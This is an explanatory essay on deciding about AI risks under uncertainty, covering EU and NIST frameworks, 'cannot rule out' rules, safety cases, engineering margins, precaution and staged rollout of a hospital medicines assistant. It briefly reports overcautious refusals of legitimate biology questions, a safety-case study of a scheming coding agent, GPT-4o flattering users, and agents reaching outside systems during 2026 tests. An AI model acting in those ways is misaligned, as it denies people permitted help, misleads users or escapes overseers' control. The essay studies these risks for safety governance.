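The language model inside the assistant comes under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with "systemic risk", which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or society as a whole.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet these obligations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer following the code's safety chapter identifies possible systemic risks, gauges their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*,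 the developer must also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office before placing the model on the market.

The Code is more specific than Article 9 about what to do when evidence is limited. Developers may express their estimates as probabilities, scores or words. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for gaps in the evidence. The Code doesn't fix the size of this margin, so two developers with the same results could reach different decisions. Developers must also do some open-ended testing, in which they look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a listed harm.

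In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework groups risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. It also defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences, but it distinguishes the three conditions more clearly than the Act does. Organisations that follow it measure the risks they can and document those they cannot or will not measure. They also prepare a procedure for responding when someone identifies a previously unknown risk. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

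The hospital could follow the framework by recording "frequency of undisclosed herbal remedies: not measured" and naming the person who would act on a report like the nurse's. This is sensible and takes little effort. But the framework is voluntary and sets no level of risk at which an organisation has to stop, so the hospital could record the gap every year without doing anything about it.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

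The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, but harm may occur while they wait for stronger evidence. The experts do not recommend particular policies, but they note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

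To see how this works as a rule, suppose the evidence puts some measure of danger between a lower value *L* and an upper value *U*, and that *T* is the threshold for extra safeguards. A developer could follow either of two rules:

wait for proof: add safeguards if L > T

cannot rule out: add safeguards if U ≥ T

In the trial of AI help for laboratory novices, *L* was 0.74 and *U* was 2.62. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, only the second rule requires extra safeguards.

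The rules also give developers different incentives. Suppose the hospital will keep the assistant's advice on combining medicines only if it can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of harmful answers above 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* formula, that takes 30,000 tests without a failure, so the 10,000 it has are too few and it must get more or restrict the function. If the hospital instead restricted the function only on proof of danger, ten tests without a failure would be as good as 30,000, because the lower confidence limit on the rate is zero in both cases. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer that doesn't know the rate risks having the function restricted, so it has a reason to test.

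The phrase needs a confidence level to mean anything, because testing can never rule out a danger completely. At 99% confidence, the hospital would need about 46,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. A developer that chooses the confidence level after seeing its results can usually get the answer it wants. The rule also has drawbacks when the feared ability turns out to be absent, such as refusals of legitimate questions from biologists.

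OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the rule. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks in a web browser, and treated it as "High" for biological and chemical dangers as a precaution. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for High.

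OpenAI's next level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. According to Reuters, the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had waited for a definite finding, the stricter controls would have come more than three weeks later.

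OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after classifying it, in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. This kind of threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, not whether the developer may release it. Once OpenAI has accepted that the model is dangerous without safeguards, the important uncertainty is whether someone can get past them. A consistent developer would apply the same rule to the safeguards and ask whether its tests can rule out a successful attack, a standard that is hard for red-teaming to meet.

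Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. In the June 2026 system card (a report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Such a judgement can mean that the evidence ruled out the ability, or only that the evidence was too weak to show it. Developers should state which they mean in the system card, because the first meaning puts the burden of proof on them and the second puts it on people who fear the model.

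The rules differ in who has to show something, and in what happens if that person cannot:

| Rule | Who has to show what | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned uses | The regulator, that the ban covers the system | The system stays on the market |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | The provider, that the remaining risk is acceptable | The provider may not sell the system |
| AI Act, minimal-risk uses | Nobody, before the sale | The system goes on sale |
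| Code of Practice | The developer, that systemic risks are acceptable | The developer adds safeguards or holds the model back |
| NIST framework | Nobody outside the organisation has to be convinced | The organisation decides |
| "Cannot rule out" | The developer, that the model is below the threshold | Stronger safeguards apply |

In the last row, the developer usually has to convince only itself, because it writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether they rule anything out. The rule also protects people only from dangers that have a threshold. OpenAI, for example, had no threshold for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

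### Safety cases and the doubts they record

A developer that has to show a system is acceptably safe for a stated use can write a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The hospital's main claim might be that the version of the assistant it tested in March is acceptably safe for answering adult patients' questions about their medicines. One smaller claim would be that the assistant rarely approves a dangerous combination, and the evidence would be the 10,000 clean tests.

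The author then looks for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For example, patients may take herbal remedies without mentioning them, so the assistant cannot check those combinations. The hospital can respond by having the assistant ask about remedies, or by narrowing the claim to the medicines that patients mention. If some doubt remains, the author records it as residual doubt and explains why it is tolerable.

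In this way a safety case can deal openly with uncertainty, even without a probability. But Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases do not aim to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm or to cover every scenario. They want developers to model the risks separately and use the results as evidence in the safety case. Without that modelling, a reader may learn that the hospital has considered herbal remedies but not whether they are likely to harm two patients a year or 200.

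A decision-maker may also rely on a safety case that is sound on paper without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, say this danger is growing because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write convincing documents. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement of what she understands about the system, the safety argument, the decision, and why she faces this decision rather than another. She should be able to explain the argument in her own words, predict how it would change if the evidence weakened, and challenge it.

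She also keeps a register of what she does *not* understand, with a separate entry for whether her decision depends on it. The hospital's medical director might write:

| Item | Does she understand it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the language model produces an answer | No | No, only on how often the answers are wrong | Records the gap |
| Why the 10,000 tests count as independent | Partly | Yes, since the limit could be 20 times higher if they are not | Has a statistician explain it, or postpones the decision |

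If the person deciding whether to approve a system can't follow the statistics, she may rely on the statistician, but she has to write down why that trust is justified. If an important gap remains and she has no good reason to trust anyone else's judgement, she should not approve the system.

The register covers only gaps the director has noticed. For the others, Barrett and colleagues suggest paying attention to unease. If she feels that something is wrong with the case, she should look for awkward facts its authors left out, or check whether the argument holds only because they drew the system's boundary too narrowly. If she is still uneasy after this search, she should record her unease in the safety case as a defeater. Under this method, OpenAI would have had to investigate its expert testers' unease about the GPT-4o update or answer it in writing.

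Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work alongside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. Looking for defeaters changed the case as they developed it. For example, they asked what would happen if someone caught the agent scheming only after customers had bought robots containing its code. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that the method leads to better decisions.

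They also found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the AI model it is buying, but that the developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply one. The hospital would have the same problem. It can use its own tests of the assistant as evidence, but for anything that depends on how the developer trained the underlying model, it has to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

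## Acting when likelihoods or effects are unknown

The hospital learned about the taped-up printouts because a nurse happened to see some. It might have found the problem sooner if a pharmacist had phoned every patient whose prescription changed and asked what dose they were taking. A patient following an old printout would have named the old dose, and the pharmacist could have corrected it without knowing about the printout. The call guards against out-of-date doses whatever their cause, even if nobody has thought of it. Engineers relied on measures like this long before they calculated accident probabilities.

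### Protection without a probability

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes four such measures that many fields of engineering share. Engineers should start with inherent safety, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a factory keeps a flammable solvent and removes every known source of sparks, some unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. If the factory switches to a solvent that doesn't burn, nobody has to foresee that chain. Similarly, the hospital could have its assistant display the relevant sentence of a leaflet instead of writing doses. The assistant might pick the wrong leaflet, but it could no longer invent a dose.

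A safety factor makes a structure stronger than it should need to be. With a factor of two, a bridge can carry twice the greatest load that engineers expect. In food safety, toxicologists traditionally used a factor of 100, allowing people one hundredth of the highest dose that had no visible effect on animals. According to Hansson, structural engineers use safety factors to guard against five things: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities, although they can rarely tell from their data how likely the extremes are. The other three concern mistakes in the engineers' own reasoning, which they can hardly correct for in a calculation based on that reasoning.

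The third measure is a mechanism that shuts a system down when someone loses control of it. The dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go, whether he has fallen asleep or had a stroke.

The fourth is a series of independent barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste. The barriers need to be ones that would fail for different reasons, so the hospital gains less than it might expect from two automatic checkers built on the same model. A pharmacist's phone call is a better second barrier because it doesn't depend on the model.

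All four measures act on a hazard or consequence that many causes share, so the designer doesn't need a complete list of causes, but she does need to know what she is protecting people from. CFCs illustrate this limit. They were inherently safer than the poisonous or flammable refrigerants they replaced, except that they damaged the ozone layer.

### The cost and size of a margin

Extra steel, spare barriers and phone calls cost money that could prevent harm elsewhere. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, which could lead to disaster. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments but carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

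A follower of Ramsey could accept this and still ask for numbers. Suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 10 million per voyage. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts missed something, in which case the ship will sink once in 1,000 voyages. Then

P(ship sinks) = 0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

This is about 100 times the original estimate, so the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million. But if the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, the cost per life saved is still about $500 million. The decision therefore depends on a figure that nobody has measured. A critic can conclude that an engineer who fits lifeboats has made a hidden estimate and should state it so that others can challenge it. The engineer can answer that a made-up figure would add nothing to her reasons.

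The hospital faces the same difficulty in choosing a margin. It would withdraw the assistant's advice on combining medicines at 100 harmful answers a year. With a safety factor of two, it would require a test that puts the upper limit at 50, which takes 12,000 clean answers instead of the 10,000 it has. This margin would be just large enough if the pharmacists overlooked half of all harmful answers. But if the 12,000 questions were rewordings of only 600, the true limit could be 1,000 a year, and a factor of two would be far too small. Engineers have more than a century of experience with safety factors for steel, but nobody has a comparable record for language models.

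*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* tentatively classes the use of safety factors as "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. This description is fair, because a fixed factor is easy to apply and check but doesn't show whether a slightly larger one would be worth the money.

Doorn and Hansson treat safety margins and probabilistic analysis as complementary in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* Analysis is especially useful for setting priorities. The hospital could use it to decide that another week of testing should go to questions about children, and keep the phone calls as protection against whatever the analysis left out. Their view seems right, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on the calls.

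### Engineering principles in machine learning

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 safety principles into four categories. In 2017, Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh looked for a counterpart to each category in machine learning:

| Category | Example from engineering | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | A solvent that doesn't burn | Models that people can understand and that rely on causes instead of coincidences |
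| Safety reserves | A bridge that can carry twice the expected load | Training that aims at more than a good average |
| Safe fail | A dead man's handle | Passing difficult or rare cases to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Training for operators | Careful design of what users see, and open data |

They also separated applications in which a low average error is good enough, such as recommending films, from those in which it isn't, such as helping to diagnose patients.

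A simple model can be safer because people can see what it relies on. Suppose a model uses five facts about each patient to predict who will fall, and gives low risk scores to those whose beds are near the nurses' desk. A nurse who reads the model will realise that these patients fall less because staff are watching them, and that the scores will be wrong if the hospital moves the desk.

Nobody can inspect a large language model in this way. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) notes that OpenAI's models grew from about 117 million adjustable numbers in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and that the training data is so large that it is hard to know exactly what it contains. Simple models remain an option for narrow tasks, but this part of the 2017 proposal is largely unworkable for general-purpose assistants. Developers and customers can still limit what an assistant can do, for example by blocking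 it from changing prescriptions, which prevents it from changing one by mistake even if its internal workings are poorly understood.

Passing difficult cases to a person has remained more common. A classifier with a "reject option" gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and a person decides instead. This would not have helped with the photograph of the herbal tablet, because the classifier was 99% confident and would have answered. Chatbots also decline some requests, but often because the subject is dangerous rather than because the model is unsure.

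Human fallback also needs enough staff. If the assistant refers 5% of its 2,000 daily questions to a pharmacist and each takes five minutes, the referrals take a little over eight hours a day. If a faulty update raises the share to 40%, they take about 67 hours a day. If the hospital doesn't have enough pharmacists to cover this, patients will wait for answers or look elsewhere, so it should decide beforehand which questions it would stop accepting.

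### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle gives governments a broader reason to act without a probability. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This wording does not establish when a measure is justified.

Munthe (2017), in *Precaution and Ethics*, considers a strict version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody should do anything that might pose a major danger. Almost any action might do so, and so might carrying on as before, so the rule permits nothing. It can also give contradictory advice when both acting and not acting are dangerous. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have doubted that anyone can formulate the principle well enough to avoid these problems.

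Munthe gives the example of a genetically modified crop that would grow without the toxins and artificial fertilisers that make present-day farming so damaging, but that might disastrously alter the ecosystem in the future. If people wait until they have ruled this out, the existing damage continues, and they could always do one more study. But planting the crop everywhere at once would be reckless.

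Munthe calls what people give up by being careful the "price of precaution". It includes the resources used for precautions and research, any harm these cause, and the benefits people miss while they wait. He argues for proportionality, meaning that what people give up should be reasonable given the dangers, the possible benefits and the quality of the evidence. If two precautions protect people equally well, people should choose the one that requires them to give up less, and they should reconsider when they learn more or find new options.

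Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of delay causes 10 units of damage from ordinary farming and the disaster would cause 1,000. A year of research certain to reveal the danger would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 1%. A second year with only a one in ten chance of revealing a danger missed in the first would be worthwhile only if the remaining chance of disaster were above 10%.

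Proportionality brings back, to some extent, the probabilities that the principle was supposed to do without. However, deciding whether a danger's probability is above or below 1% takes less evidence than estimating it exactly.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a different restriction in 2006. He would apply the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes, only to realistic threats for which people lack reliable probabilities. The other options must also have possible outcomes that are unacceptable, and people must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The crop fails the last condition if the cautious option is to continue farming as before, since people care a lot about ending that damage. Gardiner's version avoids many absurd results, but it provides no guidance in the many cases that don't meet its conditions.

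Munthe also objects to rules that apply only to new technologies, because he thinks the quality of the information about a technology matters rather than its age. This is compatible with Hansson's use of novelty as a sign of unknown dangers, since people usually know less about new things. But it means the hospital should examine its old telephone line as critically as its assistant, because some patients may have been getting bad advice from the line for years without anyone checking.

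### Learning by deployment

Some effects of a technology appear only when people use it. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. Airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Engineers greatly reduced these injuries by studying real accidents.

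Waiting for such evidence creates a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980, now called the control dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. The hospital can switch off the assistant in its first month and lose little. Three years later, switching it off would be harder if the hospital had closed the pharmacists' telephone line and given their office to another department.

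One response is to predict effects better. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) regards this as worthwhile but limited, because surprises remain and people may focus on dramatic but very unlikely scenarios. He prefers to introduce a technology gradually and learn from the results. On this view, any technology with little operating experience is a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one. A new kind of AI assistant would therefore be an experiment, unlike a bridge of a familiar design.

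Medical researchers normally ask the people in an experiment for informed consent. Van de Poel sees three obstacles to relying on it here. It may be impossible to find everyone the technology will affect. If each of them has to agree, any one person can veto something that would help millions. And people cannot be fully informed when the effects are unknown.

He therefore starts from four principles of medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions:

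- *Avoiding harm.* People should first learn what they can by other means, such as laboratory tests. They should then monitor the effects while protecting privacy, contain the dangers, expand deliberately and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should also avoid becoming locked in to the technology or weakening society's ability to recover from surprises.
- *Doing good.* It should be reasonable to expect some social benefit, and everyone should know who is responsible for what.
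- *Respecting autonomy.* A body with democratic legitimacy should approve the experiment. The people in it should receive information, have some influence over it and be able to leave.
- *Justice.* Benefits and dangers should be fairly shared, vulnerable people should have extra protection or particular benefits, and harm should be reversible or at least lead to compensation.

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval, and sets conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent a majority from sacrificing a minority. He does not require a calculation showing that benefits exceed risks, because the knowledge needed to make one is missing. He offers the conditions as a framework for argument, and stronger moral reasons can override any of them.

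According to Mollen, the philosopher Martin Peterson considers the social-experiment idea essentially irrelevant. This view is partly right, because a wrong dose does the same harm whatever anyone calls the launch, and one could argue for monitoring and fair treatment without mentioning experiments. But a hospital that thinks of the assistant as an ordinary purchase may not compare wards with and without it, and so may learn much less from the launch. Other critics say that people use "experiment" so broadly that the word has lost its analytical value. Van de Poel partly answers this complaint by restricting the idea to technologies with little operating experience, although he admits that the boundary is hard to draw.

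Mollen sets the dispute aside and applies the same four principles to deliberate tests of language models in real settings. He thinks such tests are necessary because laboratory tests cannot reproduce the settings where people will use the models. He also finds the principles hard to satisfy. People cannot easily opt out of a system used at work or in a government office, and testers may not know who was harmed. Even if testers find a fault, it may not be repaired, because engineers cannot redesign a language model after one bad outcome as they might a toaster. An institution that only pays for access to a model can change how it uses the model, or stop using it, but cannot change the model itself.

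### Releasing the hospital assistant in stages

Suppose the hospital had planned its launch along these lines:

| Stage | Who uses the assistant | What the stage could reveal | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Pharmacists, who check each reply before sending it | Common mistakes in replies | More than 4 wrong doses in 1,000 replies |
| Three months | 200 patients from one ward, all of whom pharmacists phone | Misunderstandings, and patients who stop asking for help | A serious injury that staff link to the assistant, or an unlisted harm they cannot explain |
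| One year | 20,000 patients, of whom pharmacists phone 1,000 each quarter | Rarer and slower harms | A clear rise in admissions compared with similar hospitals |
| No fixed end | Patients of every hospital in the region | Shared errors and organised misuse | A fault at several hospitals, or a new model that nobody has tested |

The number of patients limits what each stage can reveal. If an effect harms a share *f* of patients, and staff recognise a share *r* of the cases, the chance of discovering it among *n* patients is

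P(at least one recognised case) = 1 − (1 − f × r)^n

Suppose that in any three months 1 in 500 patients follows an out-of-date printout, and that phone calls uncover half of these cases. The three-month stage would have an 18% chance of revealing the problem, and the year-long stage, with 4,000 calls, would have a 98% chance. If the hospital made no calls and relied on staff who noticed 1 case in 100, the chance would be about 8% even with 4,000 patients. Recognising cases can therefore matter as much as enrolling more patients.

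The hospital cannot set a limit for printouts before anyone has thought of them, but it can set limits for broad outcomes, such as admissions, and investigate any increase. This works poorly with few patients. If 5% of a ward's 200 patients normally return to hospital within three months, the ward should expect ten to return. Twenty would be alarming, but eleven would look like chance, even if the assistant had caused the extra one.

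The hospital should write down its limits before each stage begins, because managers who have already announced the next stage will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Patients need to know that they are taking part and to have another way of getting advice, because they can't easily withdraw if the hospital has closed its telephone line. Protecting vulnerable patients is harder. If the hospital leaves out people who read English poorly, it protects them from the assistant's early mistakes but learns nothing about how well the assistant works for them. It could instead include them at the second stage with an interpreter on each call, which costs more but protects them while letting the hospital learn.

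Some harms will not appear until the last stage. Criminals have little reason to attack an assistant on one ward, but they may attack one that serves a whole region. When a new drug has a confusing name, every hospital may make the same mistake in the same week. Pharmacists may also lose practice in answering questions, and nobody will notice until the assistant breaks down. The region might therefore keep several hospitals on the old system for a few years, although their patients would miss any benefit.

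Switching off the assistant will not undo all of its effects. The printouts will still be in the cupboards, so the hospital needs a list of patients to contact. It also cannot recall private messages that have leaked. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is in a worse position, because it cannot retrieve the copies. Gradual expansion is of limited use once the model is published, so the developer needs most of its evidence before then.

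### What staged release and incident reports have caught

There is little evidence from AI. OpenAI was able to roll back the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but its small-scale trial had not caught the problem. Such a trial is poorly suited to detecting flattery if it mainly measures whether users like the replies.

Containment can fail too. The AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 were still being tested, when any harm should have stayed inside the laboratory. A developer that relies on early testing to limit harm needs separate evidence that the AI can't reach outside systems during those tests.

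Reports of accidents and near misses can reveal effects that nobody tested for. *Safety Engineering*, an encyclopedia article, describes incident reporting in air traffic and nuclear energy as an efficient way to prevent accidents. AI developers and regulators have begun to set up similar reporting systems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), found that evidence of how well current risk management works in practice is still limited. Xavier recommends deciding in advance which incidents will trigger tighter controls or suspension, though he has not tested his proposals.

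Press reports are another source. Xavier cites a finding by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that coverage of AI incidents involving fraud, cyberattacks and child safety was growing. Such coverage can give early warning but cannot show how common the incidents are, because journalists' attention shifts from one subject to another. The hospital's own reports have a similar weakness, since ten reports in a month may mean ten cases or a thousand, depending on how many people bother to write.

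The hospital's form should also include a blank space, and a pharmacist should read what people write there. If the form had only offered boxes for "wrong dose", "rude reply" and "system unavailable", the nurse would have had nowhere to record the printouts.
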